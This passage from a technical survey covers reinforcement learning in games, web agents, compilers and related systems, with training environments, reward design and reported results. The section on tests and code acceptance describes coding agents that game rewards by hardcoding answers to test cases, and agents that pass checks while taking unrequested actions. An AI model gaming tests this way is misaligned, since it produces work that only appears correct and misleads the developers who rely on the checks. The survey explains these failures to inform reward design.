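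Świechowski and Ślęzak tried to replace the judges with a neural network. Their game, Tactical Troops: Anthracite Shift, is a turn-based battle between small squads. In one match, a bot was down to two soldiers and shot through one of them to kill the last enemy. This won the game, but human players rarely sacrifice their own soldiers like this. The network checks up to 250 successive states of a match for such differences, using maps of the battlefield and statistics such as damage dealt and grenades used.

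The network achieved an F1 score of 0.92, averaged across humans and bots. For humans, F1 combines the share of "human" labels that are correct with the share of humans that the network finds. An earlier program scored 0.58, but it learned from 800 matches and the new network learned from more than 93,000, so the network's design may explain only part of the improvement.

The average mostly reflects how well the network recognized bots, which it did almost perfectly, because about 96 percent of the matches had bots on both sides. When it labelled a player human, it was right 87 percent of the time, and it missed 19 percent of the humans. All the bots used the same decision-making method, so the network may have learned to recognize that method rather than human play. If so, it could mistake an unfamiliar kind of bot for a person. Świechowski and Ślęzak suggest improving bots until they fool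 the network and then retraining it, which would need new recordings of human play.

Even a perfect measure of human-likeness would not measure enjoyment. One participant in the study by Jacob and colleagues warned from experience that agents can become toxic if they imitate people without limits. The participant said reviews improved for a while, but players' opinions worsened in the long run.

### Passing the tests and getting the code accepted

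A computer can check some of the work of agents that write software, which seems to make their goal easier. During training, the agent changes a program and earns a reward if the program passes automatic tests. But a company wants code that its developers can keep and maintain, and the tests cover only part of that.

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to add a discount for large orders, and three tests check orders of $50, $100 and $200. One solution calculates the discount correctly in ten lines. Another copies 300 lines of existing code and changes one of them, so developers will have to make every future correction twice. A third recognizes the three test orders and returns stored answers. All three pass the tests and receive the same reward, so training does not favor the first, although it is the only one a careful reviewer would accept.

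A developer could add more checks to the reward, such as a penalty for long changes. The agent might then write short code that nobody can read, much as GT Sophy found a way around each new definition of a bad collision. Executable checks on recreated websites have the same limitation. An agent can pass a check for ordering the right shoes even if it also subscribed the customer to a newsletter.

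### Asking a language model to write the reward

GT Sophy's reward took years of adjustment. *Automated Reward Design for Driving with Large Language Models* (Ma and colleagues, 2025) tried to automate this work. A person describes in ordinary language how the agent should drive, for example fast, on the track and without collisions. A language model turns the description into reward code, and an agent trains with that reward. According to Sony AI's summary of the study, the resulting agents were competitive with GT Sophy.

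This could save engineers a lot of work when they know what they want and can put it into words. Sportsmanship was hard to put into words. The instruction "avoid collisions" gives no way to decide who is to blame for one, and an early version of GT Sophy followed it literally by pulling over to the side of the road. A language model may know more about racing etiquette than an engineer, but somebody still has to watch the agent and decide whether its driving is acceptable.

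Testing a reward also takes time. Wurman and colleagues needed 7 to 12 days and about 20 PlayStations to train each agent that could race in traffic. Trying ten rewards one after another would take 70 to 120 days. Sony had enough consoles to train many agents in parallel, but most studios would have to choose more carefully which rewards to test.

### Learning from examples of good play

People can demonstrate good behaviour instead of describing it. In behavioural cloning, a network learns to choose the action that a person chose in the same situation. This method needs no reward, but Sestini and colleagues point out that it typically requires many recordings, which are difficult to gather while a game is in development. Before release, only developers and testers have played the game, and Świechowski and Ślęzak consider those play sessions too few for large-scale training.

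The team also has to choose which players to imitate. A network that learns from all of them tends towards an average of their styles. If half the players pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, averaging their steering sends the agent straight into it. Using recordings from a single group of players reduces this problem but leaves less data.

Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses demonstrations to search for a reward that would explain what the person did, then trains an agent on that reward. This can work with fewer recordings, and in principle the agent can practise in situations that nobody demonstrated. However, Sestini and colleagues warn that the training is often unstable. Many rewards can also explain the same behaviour. A goalkeeper who stands still may be saving energy or waiting for the striker to commit, and the difference will matter in situations that the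 recordings do not cover.

### Learning from people's preferences

It is often easier to recognize good play than to produce it. A designer who could never drive like a champion can watch two short recordings of an agent and say which one looks better. A second network, called a reward model, learns to give each recording a score that predicts these choices. In the usual formula, the probability that someone prefers recording A to recording B is

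P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

where R_A and R_B are the two scores. If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the actual choices as well as possible, and the agent then learns to earn a high score from the model.

Language-model developers have used human feedback in this way on a large scale. According to Sony AI, its chief scientist, Peter Stone, called this feedback one of the main differences between GPT-3 and the model behind ChatGPT. One forerunner of this approach was TAMER, a system that Stone's former student Brad Knox introduced in 2008.

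For a game, the people making the comparisons need to see what matters to players. A short recording may show whether a goalkeeper moves smoothly, but not whether an hour of playing against it is fun. The reward model also only estimates people's judgements. If its training examples don't include a car pushing another aside with its door, it may score the manoeuvre highly, and the agent can exploit that mistake like any other loophole. People then have to judge new recordings as the agent's behaviour changes. Sony's researchers had already faced a shortage of human judgements when they considered a classifier for collisions.

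Sestini and colleagues know of no work that gives designers a tool for shaping the style of a released character in this way. They also consider it unexplored whether designers would do better with demonstrations, comparisons or direct changes to the reward. A studio could find out fairly quickly on a small task such as the soldiers' movement, where training takes about two hours and a designer could judge several versions in a day.

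## Training on copies of the product or on the product itself

A team with a usable reward must still decide where the agent will practise. On a copy of the product, the agent can practise quickly, do no damage and return to the same starting point as often as it needs, but the copy will be wrong in places. Training on the product itself avoids those errors, but the product is slow and often unstable, and the agent's mistakes can affect customers. Teams therefore often divide the work between several environments, each of which has to be accurate only in the ways that matter for its part of the work.

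### Three environments for one helicopter

Gillberg and colleagues used three environments for the helicopters in Battlefield 2042.

| | Prototype | Test range | Full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | Unity3D, a widely used game engine | Frostbite, EA's own engine | Frostbite |
| Helicopter | Same controls, but different thrust, torque and turning radius | The game's own | The game's own |
| Surroundings | Only what the task needs | Flat ground, without textures or objects to hit | Complete maps |
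| Main use | Choosing observations, rewards and network design | Training many agents quickly | Testing the game |
| What carried over | The training set-up | The set-up and the flying skill | – |

The team built the prototype because the game was still too unstable for training. The game's engineers told the team which values the finished game would be able to supply, and the prototype supplied similar ones. EA's training software uses the same interface for every environment, whether in Unity3D, Frostbite or another engine, so the team could replace the environment without rewriting the learning code.

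The prototype's flight physics didn't need to be accurate because the team reused only the training set-up, not the trained policy. That set-up needed very little tuning on the test ranges for Battlefield 2042 and Dead Space, probably because both tasks involve steering through open space towards a waypoint.

The test range had to be more accurate because agents trained there would fly the game's real helicopter. It could leave out buildings, since the agent can't observe them and relies on waypoints that lead around them. The Dead Space range was similar. It was a zero-gravity space, larger than the one in the game, where the agent flew to random waypoints.

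Some errors remain, and they can be more serious in the full game. A helicopter that cuts a corner on the test range loses a little reward for straying from its line, but in the full game it may hit a tower and explode. Gillberg and colleagues don't give success rates for the three environments, so we can't tell how much performance the agents lost when they moved to the full game.

### Why textures must stay if the agent sees images

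The test range worked because the agent received numbers. A helicopter 30 metres above bare ground gets the same height reading as one 30 metres above a forest, so removing the forest does not change the agent's observations.

For an agent that sees images, removing the forest changes almost every pixel. On the test range, its network might learn that the only dark shape in view is the landing pad. In the full game, trees, shadows and roads are dark too, and the network hasn't been trained to tell them apart from the pad. Its outputs are then essentially guesses, even though the helicopter flies exactly as before. Removing the forest may also remove landmarks, such as the treelines that the camera-based racing agent relied on.

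Before removing anything from a copy, a team therefore has to check whether it affects the agent's observations or the results of its actions. If the agent reads engine state, textures affect neither. Buildings do affect the results, so the team could remove them only because another part of the system plans routes around them.

### Domain randomization

Instead of making one copy as accurate as possible, a team can train on many copies that are wrong in different ways. This is called domain randomization. At the start of each episode, the training code draws new settings for the simulator at random, and the algorithm looks for the policy π with the highest average value:

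maximize the average of V_ξ(π) over random settings ξ

Here ξ is one complete set of settings, and V_ξ(π) is the value of the policy π in a simulator with those settings. If the settings vary widely enough, the product should look to the agent like one more variation.

Suppose a simulated helicopter hovers when its throttle is at 0.5 divided by the strength of its engine. With the standard strength of 1, an agent can learn to hold the throttle at 0.5. If the strength varies between 0.8 and 1.2, the right throttle varies between 0.63 and 0.42, and an agent that always chooses 0.5 will sink in some episodes and climb in others. To score well in all of them, it has to notice when it is sinking or climbing and adjust the throttle. That skill still works if the real engine has a strength of 0.9, or if designers later change it to 1.1.

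The agent needs an observation that reveals the difference, such as its vertical speed or acceleration. Without one, it can only choose a compromise that suits none of the engines well.

The survey by Da and colleagues describes two main kinds of randomization. One varies what the agent sees, including textures, lighting, colours and camera position. The other varies how the environment responds, for example its friction or the strength of a motor. The survey also cites work in which random delays during training made policies more robust to real-world delays. A team could use the same method to train an agent for a game that keeps running while the agent chooses an action.

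Da and colleagues warn that varying too many settings at once can make training unstable or stop it from converging. One remedy, which OpenAI used for a robot in 2019, is to start with small variations and widen them automatically as the policy improves. Another method concentrates training on the variations on which the policy performs worst.

Randomization also covers only the differences that someone thought to include. Varying engine strength, for example, does not add a building that the simulator lacks. If a team can take measurements from the product, it can use them to correct the simulator. Grounded action transformation does this with two models. The first learns from product data to predict what an action leads to in the product, and the second finds the action that would produce the same result in the simulator. When the agent chooses 0.5 throttle during training, the simulator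 might carry out 0.45, because that makes the simulated helicopter move as the one in the product would. This method needs some data from the product, but much less than training the whole policy there.

### Fast approximate games or the full game

Researchers disagree about how well this approach can work for large games. Sestini and colleagues (2026) write that one side builds fast, less accurate simulators, randomizes them, and moves the trained agent into the full game. They give PufferLib as an example.

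The main argument for training on a copy is speed. A copy that runs at a million steps per second produces 3.6 billion steps in an hour, about 700 times as many as EA's football game produces in a 12-hour session at 120 steps per second. The agent can therefore practise in a huge number of variations, and the team can test a new reward in about an hour instead of overnight.

Sestini and colleagues nevertheless consider it more practical to train the agent in the full game and have it learn more from each step. Their main objection is the effort of building a simulator. Whether a goalkeeper is well positioned depends on the ball, the strikers, the defenders and the hand-written code that takes over when someone shoots. A simplified football game would have to reproduce all of these well enough that good positions in it were also good in the real game. Someone would also have to update it as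 the real game changed, which training in the real game avoids.

This argument is convincing for the goalkeeper, but less so for agents whose tasks depend on fewer parts of a game. EA itself trained helicopters on a simplified copy, which took little work to make because the team removed things from the real game instead of writing new flight physics. The soldiers in Battlefield 6 also trained in a reduced copy, a version of the game without graphics. Before writing a new simulator, a studio should probably find out how much of its existing game it can switch off.

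Sestini and colleagues did not train the same agent on both a copy of the game and the game itself, so their argument relies on experience and estimated costs. A fast simulator may still be worth building for a studio that can use it for several games, or for a task with simple physics.

### Recording and generating websites

Developers of web agents usually can't switch off parts of a website, because they don't have its code. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) points out that an agent practising on the real site may interfere with other users, break the site's rules or be blocked. Systems such as WEBSERV can run hundreds of copies of a site, but somebody has to make the first copy.

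Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *WEBLICA*, tried two ways of doing this at Apple. The first was to record real sites. When a browser opens a page, it sends many requests and receives text, images and code in reply. Their system stores these replies and later returns them to the agent without contacting the site.

The main difficulty is that the same request rarely looks the same twice. A search for shoes might include the exact time and a temporary code for the visitor, so on the next visit it no longer matches the stored request. The system solves this in several stages:

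1. A language-model agent browses the site while the system records all traffic.
2. The system replays the session and notes which requests find no stored reply.
3. It compares these with similar requests in the recording to find the parts that changed.
4. It writes rules for that site to ignore those parts, and supplies made-up replies for unimportant requests, such as visitor statistics.
5. It tests the recording with the network disconnected and keeps it only if an agent can complete the task.

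This produced 15,600 recorded environments, each with a task. They look exactly like real sites but reproduce only what was recorded. If nobody searched for boots during the recording, the copy can't show the results that the real site would have shown. Keeping only the tasks that an agent completed probably also removes many of the hardest ones.

Kar and colleagues also used a second method, in which a coding agent, Claude Code, writes new websites. They first listed skills that websites require, such as choosing a date or using a map. Each new site combines a skill with one of 1,160 subjects, from banking to zoology, and one of 961 visual styles. Without the subjects and styles, the sites came out too similar. The coding agent takes screenshots of its work and fixes faults until the site and its tasks function. The team generated 2,810 sites and set aside 250 for testing.

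These sites run without a server or database and store changes, such as the contents of a shopping cart, in the browser. They respond to an action in 50 to 150 milliseconds, down from about 1.5 seconds. But training became only 30 to 40 percent faster overall, presumably because the language model's computation took up much of the remaining time.

### Results from the copied sites

Kar and colleagues started with Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model that reads text and images. They first trained it to imitate 51,700 successful attempts by a larger model, then used reinforcement learning on the copied sites, with GPT-4o judging whether each attempt had succeeded. GPT-4o agreed with human judges 88 percent of the time.

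They tested the trained models on live websites, including Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 popular sites. The untrained model completed 28.6 percent of these tasks. Training on recorded sites raised this to 35.3 percent, and training on generated sites raised it to 39.2 percent. Training on generated sites also gave better results on a set of less common tasks, while training on recorded sites gave slightly better results on shopping. Mixing the two brought no further gain in early attempts.

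Surprisingly, the agent learned more from invented websites than from recordings of real ones. One reason may be that an agent can explore a generated site freely, whereas a recording responds only to certain requests. Kar and colleagues also drew up their list of skills by watching a model attempt the Online-Mind2Web tasks, so the agent practised the kinds of skills that test required, which may have given the generated sites an advantage.

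The agent's score rose 13.7 points on the generated sites set aside for testing, from 56.9 to 70.6 percent, and 10.6 points on the live sites. The tasks differ, so the gains aren't strictly comparable, but much of what the agent learned seems to have carried over to the live sites. Kar and colleagues acknowledge that a gap remains. Their recordings don't change as real sites do, and their generated sites lack some features of real ones.

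### Rebuilding a site together with its database

Neither of Apple's methods copies what happens on a website's server, but Chae and colleagues tried to rebuild that too. In their system, VeriEnv, a coding agent works from screenshots of a real site to build a working imitation with its own database. The agent then operates the imitation through a browser and repairs the faults it finds. This took an average of 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 per site, including creating the tasks.

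With access to the database, a short program can check the agent's answer, so a language model doesn't have to judge whether it sounds right. In one task, the agent has to sort apartments in Columbus, Ohio, by price and report the name and price of the cheapest. The checking program queries the database for the same information and compares the result with the agent's answer.

Such a check gives the same result every time, but it can still be wrong. Four graduate students examined a sample of 30 tasks and found that 90 percent could be completed as described, but that the automatic check judged success correctly in only 76 percent. Most errors arose because resetting a site filled its database with different random data, so the stored answer no longer matched. Chae and colleagues say that running the checking program again fixes these cases. Until someone does so, the agent gets no reward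 for correct answers to those tasks.

In an analysis of 136 attempts to rebuild sites, 39 failed, often because the coding agent did not produce a working start-up script. Sites that depend on video or large documents were also difficult to rebuild. For safety, the checking tools leave out payments and logins, which are among the actions where a mistake on a real site would matter most.

The training method was simpler than full reinforcement learning. Two small language models attempted tasks on 97 rebuilt sites, and each was then trained to imitate its own successful attempts. On live sites from Online-Mind2Web, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 13.2 to 20.5 percent and LLaMA-3.2-3B's from 11.4 to 24.5 percent. These scores cover only 220 of the 300 tasks, because the other 80 were on sites that blocked agents or caused similar problems.

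Chae and colleagues argue that the gap between copy and reality is much smaller for websites than for robots, provided the copy reproduces how the site works. To test this, they trained agents on copies of three kinds of site and then ran them on the originals. The agents improved steadily, and by more than agents trained on the originals with a different method. But that method also used vaguer tasks and a language model as judge, so the comparison doesn't show that the copies themselves were better. The originals were themselves research sites, which are far simpler than a large commercial shop.

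### Training on the live web

Live websites offer more variety than any of these copies. *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) collected 292,092 training tasks on 127,645 real sites. It combined ten existing task sets and used GPT-4o to break complicated tasks into easier ones. GPT-4o also listed the facts each answer had to contain, and the agent earned a reward only if it met every requirement.

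The greatest obstacle was waiting for web pages. In a simple training system, hundreds of browsers take each step together, so all of them wait for the slowest page. WebGym lets each browser continue as soon as its own page is ready. With 24 graphics processors and 128 ordinary processor cores, it completed 1,800 attempts in 30 minutes at about 13 steps per second, four to five times as fast as the simple system. Some sites refused access, so the software kept a list of them and skipped them in later training.

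The agent learned by imitating its own successful attempts, leaving out steps that had no visible effect. On a test of 1,167 tasks, using only websites that had not appeared in training, its success rate rose from 26.2 to 42.9 percent. GPT-4o scored 27.1 percent.

Training on a variety of subjects helped. When Bai and colleagues removed half of the subject areas from training, the best score fell from 34.5 to 31.0 percent, even though there were still far more tasks than the agent had time to attempt. Concentrating on difficult tasks eventually made the agent worse, probably because there were fewer of them and it saw the same ones too often. Lowering the limit on steps per attempt brought the largest improvement, from 38.2 to 42.9 percent. The lower limit saved time, and it may also have stopped the agent from learning long, indirect routes that succeeded by chance.

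### OpenWebRL

*OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a project by the University of Illinois and Microsoft, gives the most detailed account of reinforcement learning on live websites. The researchers chose a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to keep the cost down.

The model first learned from demonstrations by a related model almost 60 times its size, which attempted thousands of tasks four times each. GPT-4.1 judged which attempts succeeded. The team kept the shortest successful attempt at each task and limited the number from any one site, which left 412 demonstrations on 70 websites. Using 1,900 less strictly chosen demonstrations led to a worse agent after reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues suspect that too much imitation leaves a model less able to change.

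For reinforcement learning, they selected about 2,200 tasks from WebGym's collection, removing near-duplicates, unstable sites and anything that overlapped with their tests. The agent has 13 actions:

- click, hover and drag
- type text and press keys
- scroll, open an address, go back and wait
- open, switch and close tabs
- finish and give an answer

The agent can request several actions at once. After each action, the browser returns a short message about the result. From these messages, the agent can learn that a click opened a new page, that scrolling had no effect because it was already at the end of the page, or that a text field contains "New York, NY" instead of what it typed. The agent sees only the latest screenshot, but it keeps all the earlier messages and its own written reasoning.

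In a shorter version of the training, the agent completed 65.0 percent of the Online-Mind2Web tasks with these details, 57.0 percent without the messages, and 41.3 percent without its earlier reasoning. A screenshot often doesn't show whether a click worked, and an agent that can't remember its plan has to work it out again at every step.

### Separating the site's failures from the agent's

OpenWebRL compares five attempts at the same task. An attempt earns 1 if it succeeds, 0 if it fails and −1 if the agent repeatedly gives commands that the software can't read. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes attempts that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

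Suppose the agent makes five good attempts, but the website breaks down during two of them. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49. The three successful attempts receive (1 − 0.6) / 0.49 = 0.82, while the two interrupted ones receive (0 − 0.6) / 0.49 = −1.22. The algorithm would discourage everything the agent did in those two, although the agent made no mistake.

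Yang and colleagues reduce this problem in several ways. Each attempt runs in its own isolated browser, so a crash or an old cookie can't affect another attempt. The software retries pages that don't load and records why every attempt ended. It can exclude an attempt from learning if the training system failed, and can add repeatedly unreachable sites to a list to avoid. The algorithm also discards any group in which all five attempts earned the same reward, so the agent learns nothing, rather than something false, from a site that blocks every attempt.

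The separation is incomplete, because some attempts that end in a browser error still count as failures. A CAPTCHA page also loads normally, so the software may treat it like any other page. If it appears in only some of the five attempts, the failures it causes can still be counted against the agent.

Judging success is also harder on a live site. In one attempt, the agent had to find the five-star dentist nearest to a particular postcode. The site's search was set to the town of Quincy, probably because of where the agent's computer was, and the agent reported a dentist there. The model acting as judge rejected the answer because the town was wrong. When the team used a weaker model as judge, rewards rose during training while real performance fell. GPT-4.1 was reliable enough, but cost about $545 per training run. The team later trained a small model to imitate GPT-4.1's judgements, which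 gave almost the same average result.

### How well live training worked

The main training run took about 300 hours of GPU computation, and a second stage followed with longer attempts. On Online-Mind2Web, the model completed 32.0 percent of tasks before training, 47.0 percent after training on demonstrations, and 67.0 percent after reinforcement learning. Its scores on two other sets of live tasks also rose, from 33.3 to 64.0 percent for shopping and from 52.6 to 74.1 percent for general browsing.

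The next table compares the four projects.

| Project | Where the agent practised | Test on live sites | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kar and colleagues | Recorded sites | Online-Mind2Web | 28.6% | 35.3% |
| Kar and colleagues | Generated sites | Online-Mind2Web | 28.6% | 39.2% |
| Chae and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Rebuilt sites | 220 tasks from Online-Mind2Web | 13.2% | 20.5% |
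| Chae and colleagues, LLaMA-3.2-3B | Rebuilt sites | 220 tasks from Online-Mind2Web | 11.4% | 24.5% |
| Bai and colleagues | Live sites | 1,167 tasks on unseen sites | 26.2% | 42.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | Live sites | Online-Mind2Web | 32.0% | 67.0% |

The two projects that used live sites report the largest gains, but the table doesn't prove that live sites are better for training, because the projects also used different models, learning methods and judges. OpenWebRL's messages alone accounted for eight points, and a team could add similar messages to a copied site. To settle the question, someone would have to train the same model in the same way on live sites and on copies of them.

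The 67.0 percent figure also depends on a paid browser service that solves the puzzles many sites use to keep out automated visitors. Yang and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts made without this service. Blocked pages, pages that didn't load and similar problems caused 51 of the failures. Mistakes in reasoning or missing knowledge caused 27, clicking in the wrong place or misreading the page caused 13, and unclear tasks or wrong judgements caused the remaining 9. A company that plans to use an agent on other people's sites might therefore gain more from permission to access them than from further training.

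### Do general models make the gap smaller?

Pretrained models learn from vast amounts of text and images before they are trained to operate a browser. Some researchers hope these models will need little practice in each new product, because they have already learned what a search box or a shopping cart is for.

OpenWebRL largely supports this. The large model that supplied the demonstrations completed 63.7 percent of the Online-Mind2Web tasks without any of the project's training. The small model scored 3.3 points higher after training, a difference of only ten tasks that could be due to chance. A modest amount of practice on the product thus brought a small model to roughly the level a much larger one reached through general training. An agent that began with random weights would be very unlikely to complete even one purchase by chance, so it would have almost no successes to learn from.

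Despite its general knowledge, the small model still benefited from practice, which more than doubled its score. The demonstrations mattered most for hard tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate on those tasks by 22.3 points when it started from the demonstrations, compared with 2.3 points when it started from the untrained model.

These tests also favour pretrained models by using popular public websites, which resemble many pages the models have probably seen. A company's internal accounting program may have unusual rules that appear nowhere on the public internet. Pretraining reduces the experience an agent needs, but it doesn't help with sites that block the agent or with the cost and delay of running a large model.

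### Learning from customers and their records

Web agents that practise on live sites still work on invented tasks. A company could instead let its agent learn from real customers. The agent would then train on exactly the situations that arise in the product, in the right proportions, and on customers' real reactions, neither of which a simulator can guarantee.

Training on the product itself is risky because a reinforcement-learning agent has to try actions whose results it doesn't yet know. If a service makes a million decisions a day and tries something unusual in 1 percent of them, 10,000 customers a day may receive a choice that the company has reason to think is worse. That may be acceptable if a video is slightly blurred for two seconds, but not if the agent cancels an order. Da and colleagues cite the consequences of harmful actions as one reason most training still takes place in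 simulators. They also describe action shielding, in which a separate program checks every action against fixed limits and changes or rejects the unsafe ones. This prevents mistakes that someone foresaw, but it also stops the agent from discovering whether a forbidden action would have worked.

Learning from existing records avoids new risks to customers, but each record shows only what followed the action the old system chose. Suppose a streaming service chose the sharpest picture in 2 percent of cases on a certain kind of connection, and a new policy would choose it in 50 percent. A common method for estimating the new policy's performance gives each record of that choice a weight of 50 / 2 = 25. Only 200 of 10,000 recorded decisions would include that choice, so a few unusual viewers can distort the estimate. If the old system never chose the sharpest picture, the records can't show what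 would have happened if it had.

Long tasks make this worse because the weights multiply. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten recorded actions, the whole sequence receives a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and one customer's lucky outcome could outweigh the results of a thousand others. Policies learned from records therefore usually have to stay close to what the old system did, which limits how much they can improve on it.

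Some products avoid the difficulty by learning something simpler than a policy. Fugu, for example, was trained on Puffer's real traffic to predict download times. A team can also combine recorded data with new practice, as EA did when it started its goalkeeper agent's training with recordings of the hand-written goalkeeper.

Records can also mislead because they leave out the reasons for a decision. Suppose a shop's staff offer discounts mainly to customers who are already angry. The records will show that customers who get discounts complain more often, and an agent that can't tell they were already angry may learn that discounts cause complaints. More records of the same kind won't fix this. The shop would have to record what the staff knew at the time, or offer some discounts at random, which again means experimenting on customers.

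## Combining a learned agent with hand-written code

An agent that has less to learn needs less experience and can do less harm while gathering it. Several teams that brought reinforcement learning into a large product therefore used it for one part of the job and handled the rest with ordinary code.

### State machines and behaviour trees

Many characters in commercial games run on a finite state machine, which consists of states and rules for moving between them. A guard might have the states "patrol", "chase" and "attack". It starts to chase when it sees the player, attacks when the player is within two metres, and returns to patrol after losing sight of the player for five seconds. The guard is always in exactly one state, so a designer who sees it behave oddly can look up which rule put it there.

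State machines get harder to manage as they grow. Three states allow at most 3 × 2 = 6 transitions between them, but 20 states allow 20 × 19 = 380. Few characters need every possible transition, but a programmer who adds a state has to consider how it connects to each existing one.

A behaviour tree arranges the same kind of decisions into branches. The leaves are tasks, such as walking to a place or firing a weapon, and the nodes above them control which tasks run. A sequence runs its branches in order, such as walking to a door, opening it and going through. A selector picks one branch according to the situation, such as the branch for fleeing when the agent is badly hurt. A decorator modifies a single branch, for example by repeating it.

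Studios keep hand-written systems because designers can read them, change one part and predict the result. To make a guard flee at half health instead of a quarter, a designer changes one number, and the guard still patrols exactly as before. A neural network has no such number, because each weight can affect many different decisions.

### From a goal to a helicopter's controls

Gillberg and colleagues added their helicopter policy to AutoPlayers, the scripted system EA uses to test several of its games. EA needs such a system because manual testing would take too long. Testing the 601 features of Battlefield V, an earlier game in the series, would have taken people about half a million hours, or roughly 300 years of work for one person.

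A tester gives an AutoPlayers bot an objective such as "move", "defend" or "follow", and can add conditions such as ignoring enemies. In a fight, the bot follows fixed rules based on factors such as enemy distance and weapon range. Its locomotion code steers it along a path of waypoints, with different versions for walking, driving a tank and flying a helicopter. The team replaced only the helicopter version with a learned agent, and in Dead Space only the zero-gravity version.

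Suppose a tester wants a bot to defend a point on the far side of the map and to fly there:

1. The script chooses the point and gives the bot its objective.
2. AutoPlayers works out a path of waypoints, and the hand-written code walks the bot to a helicopter.
3. When the bot enters the pilot's seat, the learned policy takes over the steering.
4. The game collects a new observation, including the positions of the next two waypoints, and passes the three latest ones to the network.
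5. The network returns five values, perhaps 0.7 for throttle, −0.2 for pitch, 0.1 for yaw, 0 for roll and 0.3 for firing.
6. The locomotion code sends the first four to the game as flight controls, together with any other inputs from AutoPlayers. The helicopter does not fire, because the fifth value is below 0.5.
7. Steps 4 to 6 repeat until the helicopter lands. The bot climbs out, and the hand-written code walks it to the point.

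The policy isn't given the objective as an input, so a tester can change the objective without retraining the policy. The policy also can't pick a bad destination, because it doesn't choose destinations. However, it will follow a bad path, because it can't observe buildings.

Gillberg and colleagues advise other studios to build the scripted system first and add reinforcement learning only where scripts fall short. Scripts are the easiest way to get the level of control that many tests need, and training one agent to do everything would mean teaching it things that existing code already does well.

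### The goalkeeper and the foot soldiers

EA's goalkeeper runs on a state machine that switches between activities such as positioning and saving. Positioning, which covers most of a match, had its own state machine, with states for situations such as closing down a striker's angle on the goal. According to Sestini and colleagues, players could see the goalkeeper switch abruptly between these states, and the whole structure had become hard to extend.

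The learned policy replaced the inner machine with a single network that handles all positioning, so positioning no longer involves switches. When somebody shoots, the outer machine still hands control to the hand-written saving code, so a good position is one from which that code can get the goalkeeper to the ball. The experiments used EA SPORTS FC 25, and EA announced in March 2026 that FC 26 uses reinforcement learning for its goalkeepers.

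In Battlefield 6, the soldiers run on a behaviour tree combined with a planner, which works backwards from a goal to find a series of actions that leads to it. Sestini and colleagues used a learned agent to replace only the leaf that moves a soldier to a destination, and hand-written code still handles aiming and shooting.

To check that the parts worked together, Sestini and colleagues ran 20 one-on-one duels between a soldier with learned movement and a fully hand-written one. The soldier with learned movement won 11. They conclude that the two perform about equally well, but 20 duels can show very little. If the soldiers were equally good, the first would win 11 or more duels 41 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval for its true win rate runs from about 32 to 77 percent, so the new soldier could be much worse or much better than the old one.

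The test does make a complete failure unlikely. If the new movement had disrupted the soldier's aim enough to cut its long-run win rate to 20 percent, the soldier would win 11 out of 20 duels in fewer than one test in a thousand. Measuring the win rate to within five percentage points would take about 400 duels, which seems feasible for a team that can run 240 soldiers at once.

### Advising a compiler

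Google divides the work in a similar way inside LLVM, a widely used compiler. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a processor. It makes many choices along the way, mostly by rules of thumb called heuristics. *MLGO* (Trofin, Lin and colleagues, 2021) replaced one of these heuristics with a small neural network.

The heuristic concerns inlining, replacing a call to a function with a copy of the function's code. Suppose a call takes up 5 bytes and the function 40. If the program calls the function once, inlining saves 5 bytes, because the call disappears and the original function is no longer needed. If the program calls it ten times, the calls and the function take up 90 bytes, while ten copies take up 400. But if every call passes in a fixed value, the compiler may be able to simplify each copy to 4 bytes, for a total of 40, so the best choice depends on simplifications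 that the compiler has not made yet.

For each call, the network receives 11 numbers, such as the sizes of the two functions and how many constants the call passes, and outputs yes or no. The reward is the total reduction in size, measured after compilation because the effect of a single choice isn't known before then. The network first learned to imitate the existing heuristic, then improved through PPO, the algorithm that also trained EA's helicopters.

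On the program used for training, PPO made the code 4.95 percent smaller than LLVM's strongest size-reduction setting did. Evolution strategies, a method that randomly changes the network's weights and moves them in the direction that helped, reached 5.94 percent with a larger network but took about 60 times as much computation. On other programs, the reduction was as high as 7 percent. The network added about 1 percent to total compilation time.

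Google later trained a second policy to handle register allocation, the choice of which values to keep in the processor's few fastest storage locations. Google's *MLGO* (2022) reports that this policy let data-centre programs answer 0.3 to 1.5 percent more queries per second, and that the gain lasted for months after deployment. In a 2022 panel discussion, *Machine Learning Guided Optimizations (MLGO) in LLVM*, Doerfert, Hosek and colleagues put the savings from inlining at up to 20 percent.

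A bad decision in either place makes a program larger or slower but not incorrect. Before using the network to decide on a call, LLVM checks whether it can legally inline the function and whether the programmer has specified what to do. The network only chooses between two versions of the program that do the same thing, and hand-written code makes the change. Trofin and colleagues chose this division deliberately. They also ruled out training while the compiler is in use, so that the same code always produces the same program.

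The helicopter has no such protection, because every throttle value between −1 and 1 is a legal input, including some that crash it.

MLGO was still in use in late 2025. *Magellan*, a talk to LLVM developers by Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2025), listed Chrome on mobile phones, the Fuchsia operating system and Google's search app for Android as products that rely on the inlining policy. A paper with the same title (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) adds that Google had trained the current network about two years earlier, using evolution strategies and then imitation. The current network therefore did not come from PPO, and it has gone much longer without retraining than any agent in a game under development could. However, the method has not spread far within the compiler. LLVM's *Machine Learning - Guided Optimization* documentation still lists only two uses, inlining for size and register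 allocation.

### A database that changes one rule at a time

A database query describes the result someone wants, and a program called a query optimizer decides how to obtain it. To find all orders that Norwegian customers placed in May, a database can start with the Norwegian customers or with the orders from May. Both plans return the same list, but one may take far longer, so a poor choice affects only speed, as in the compiler.

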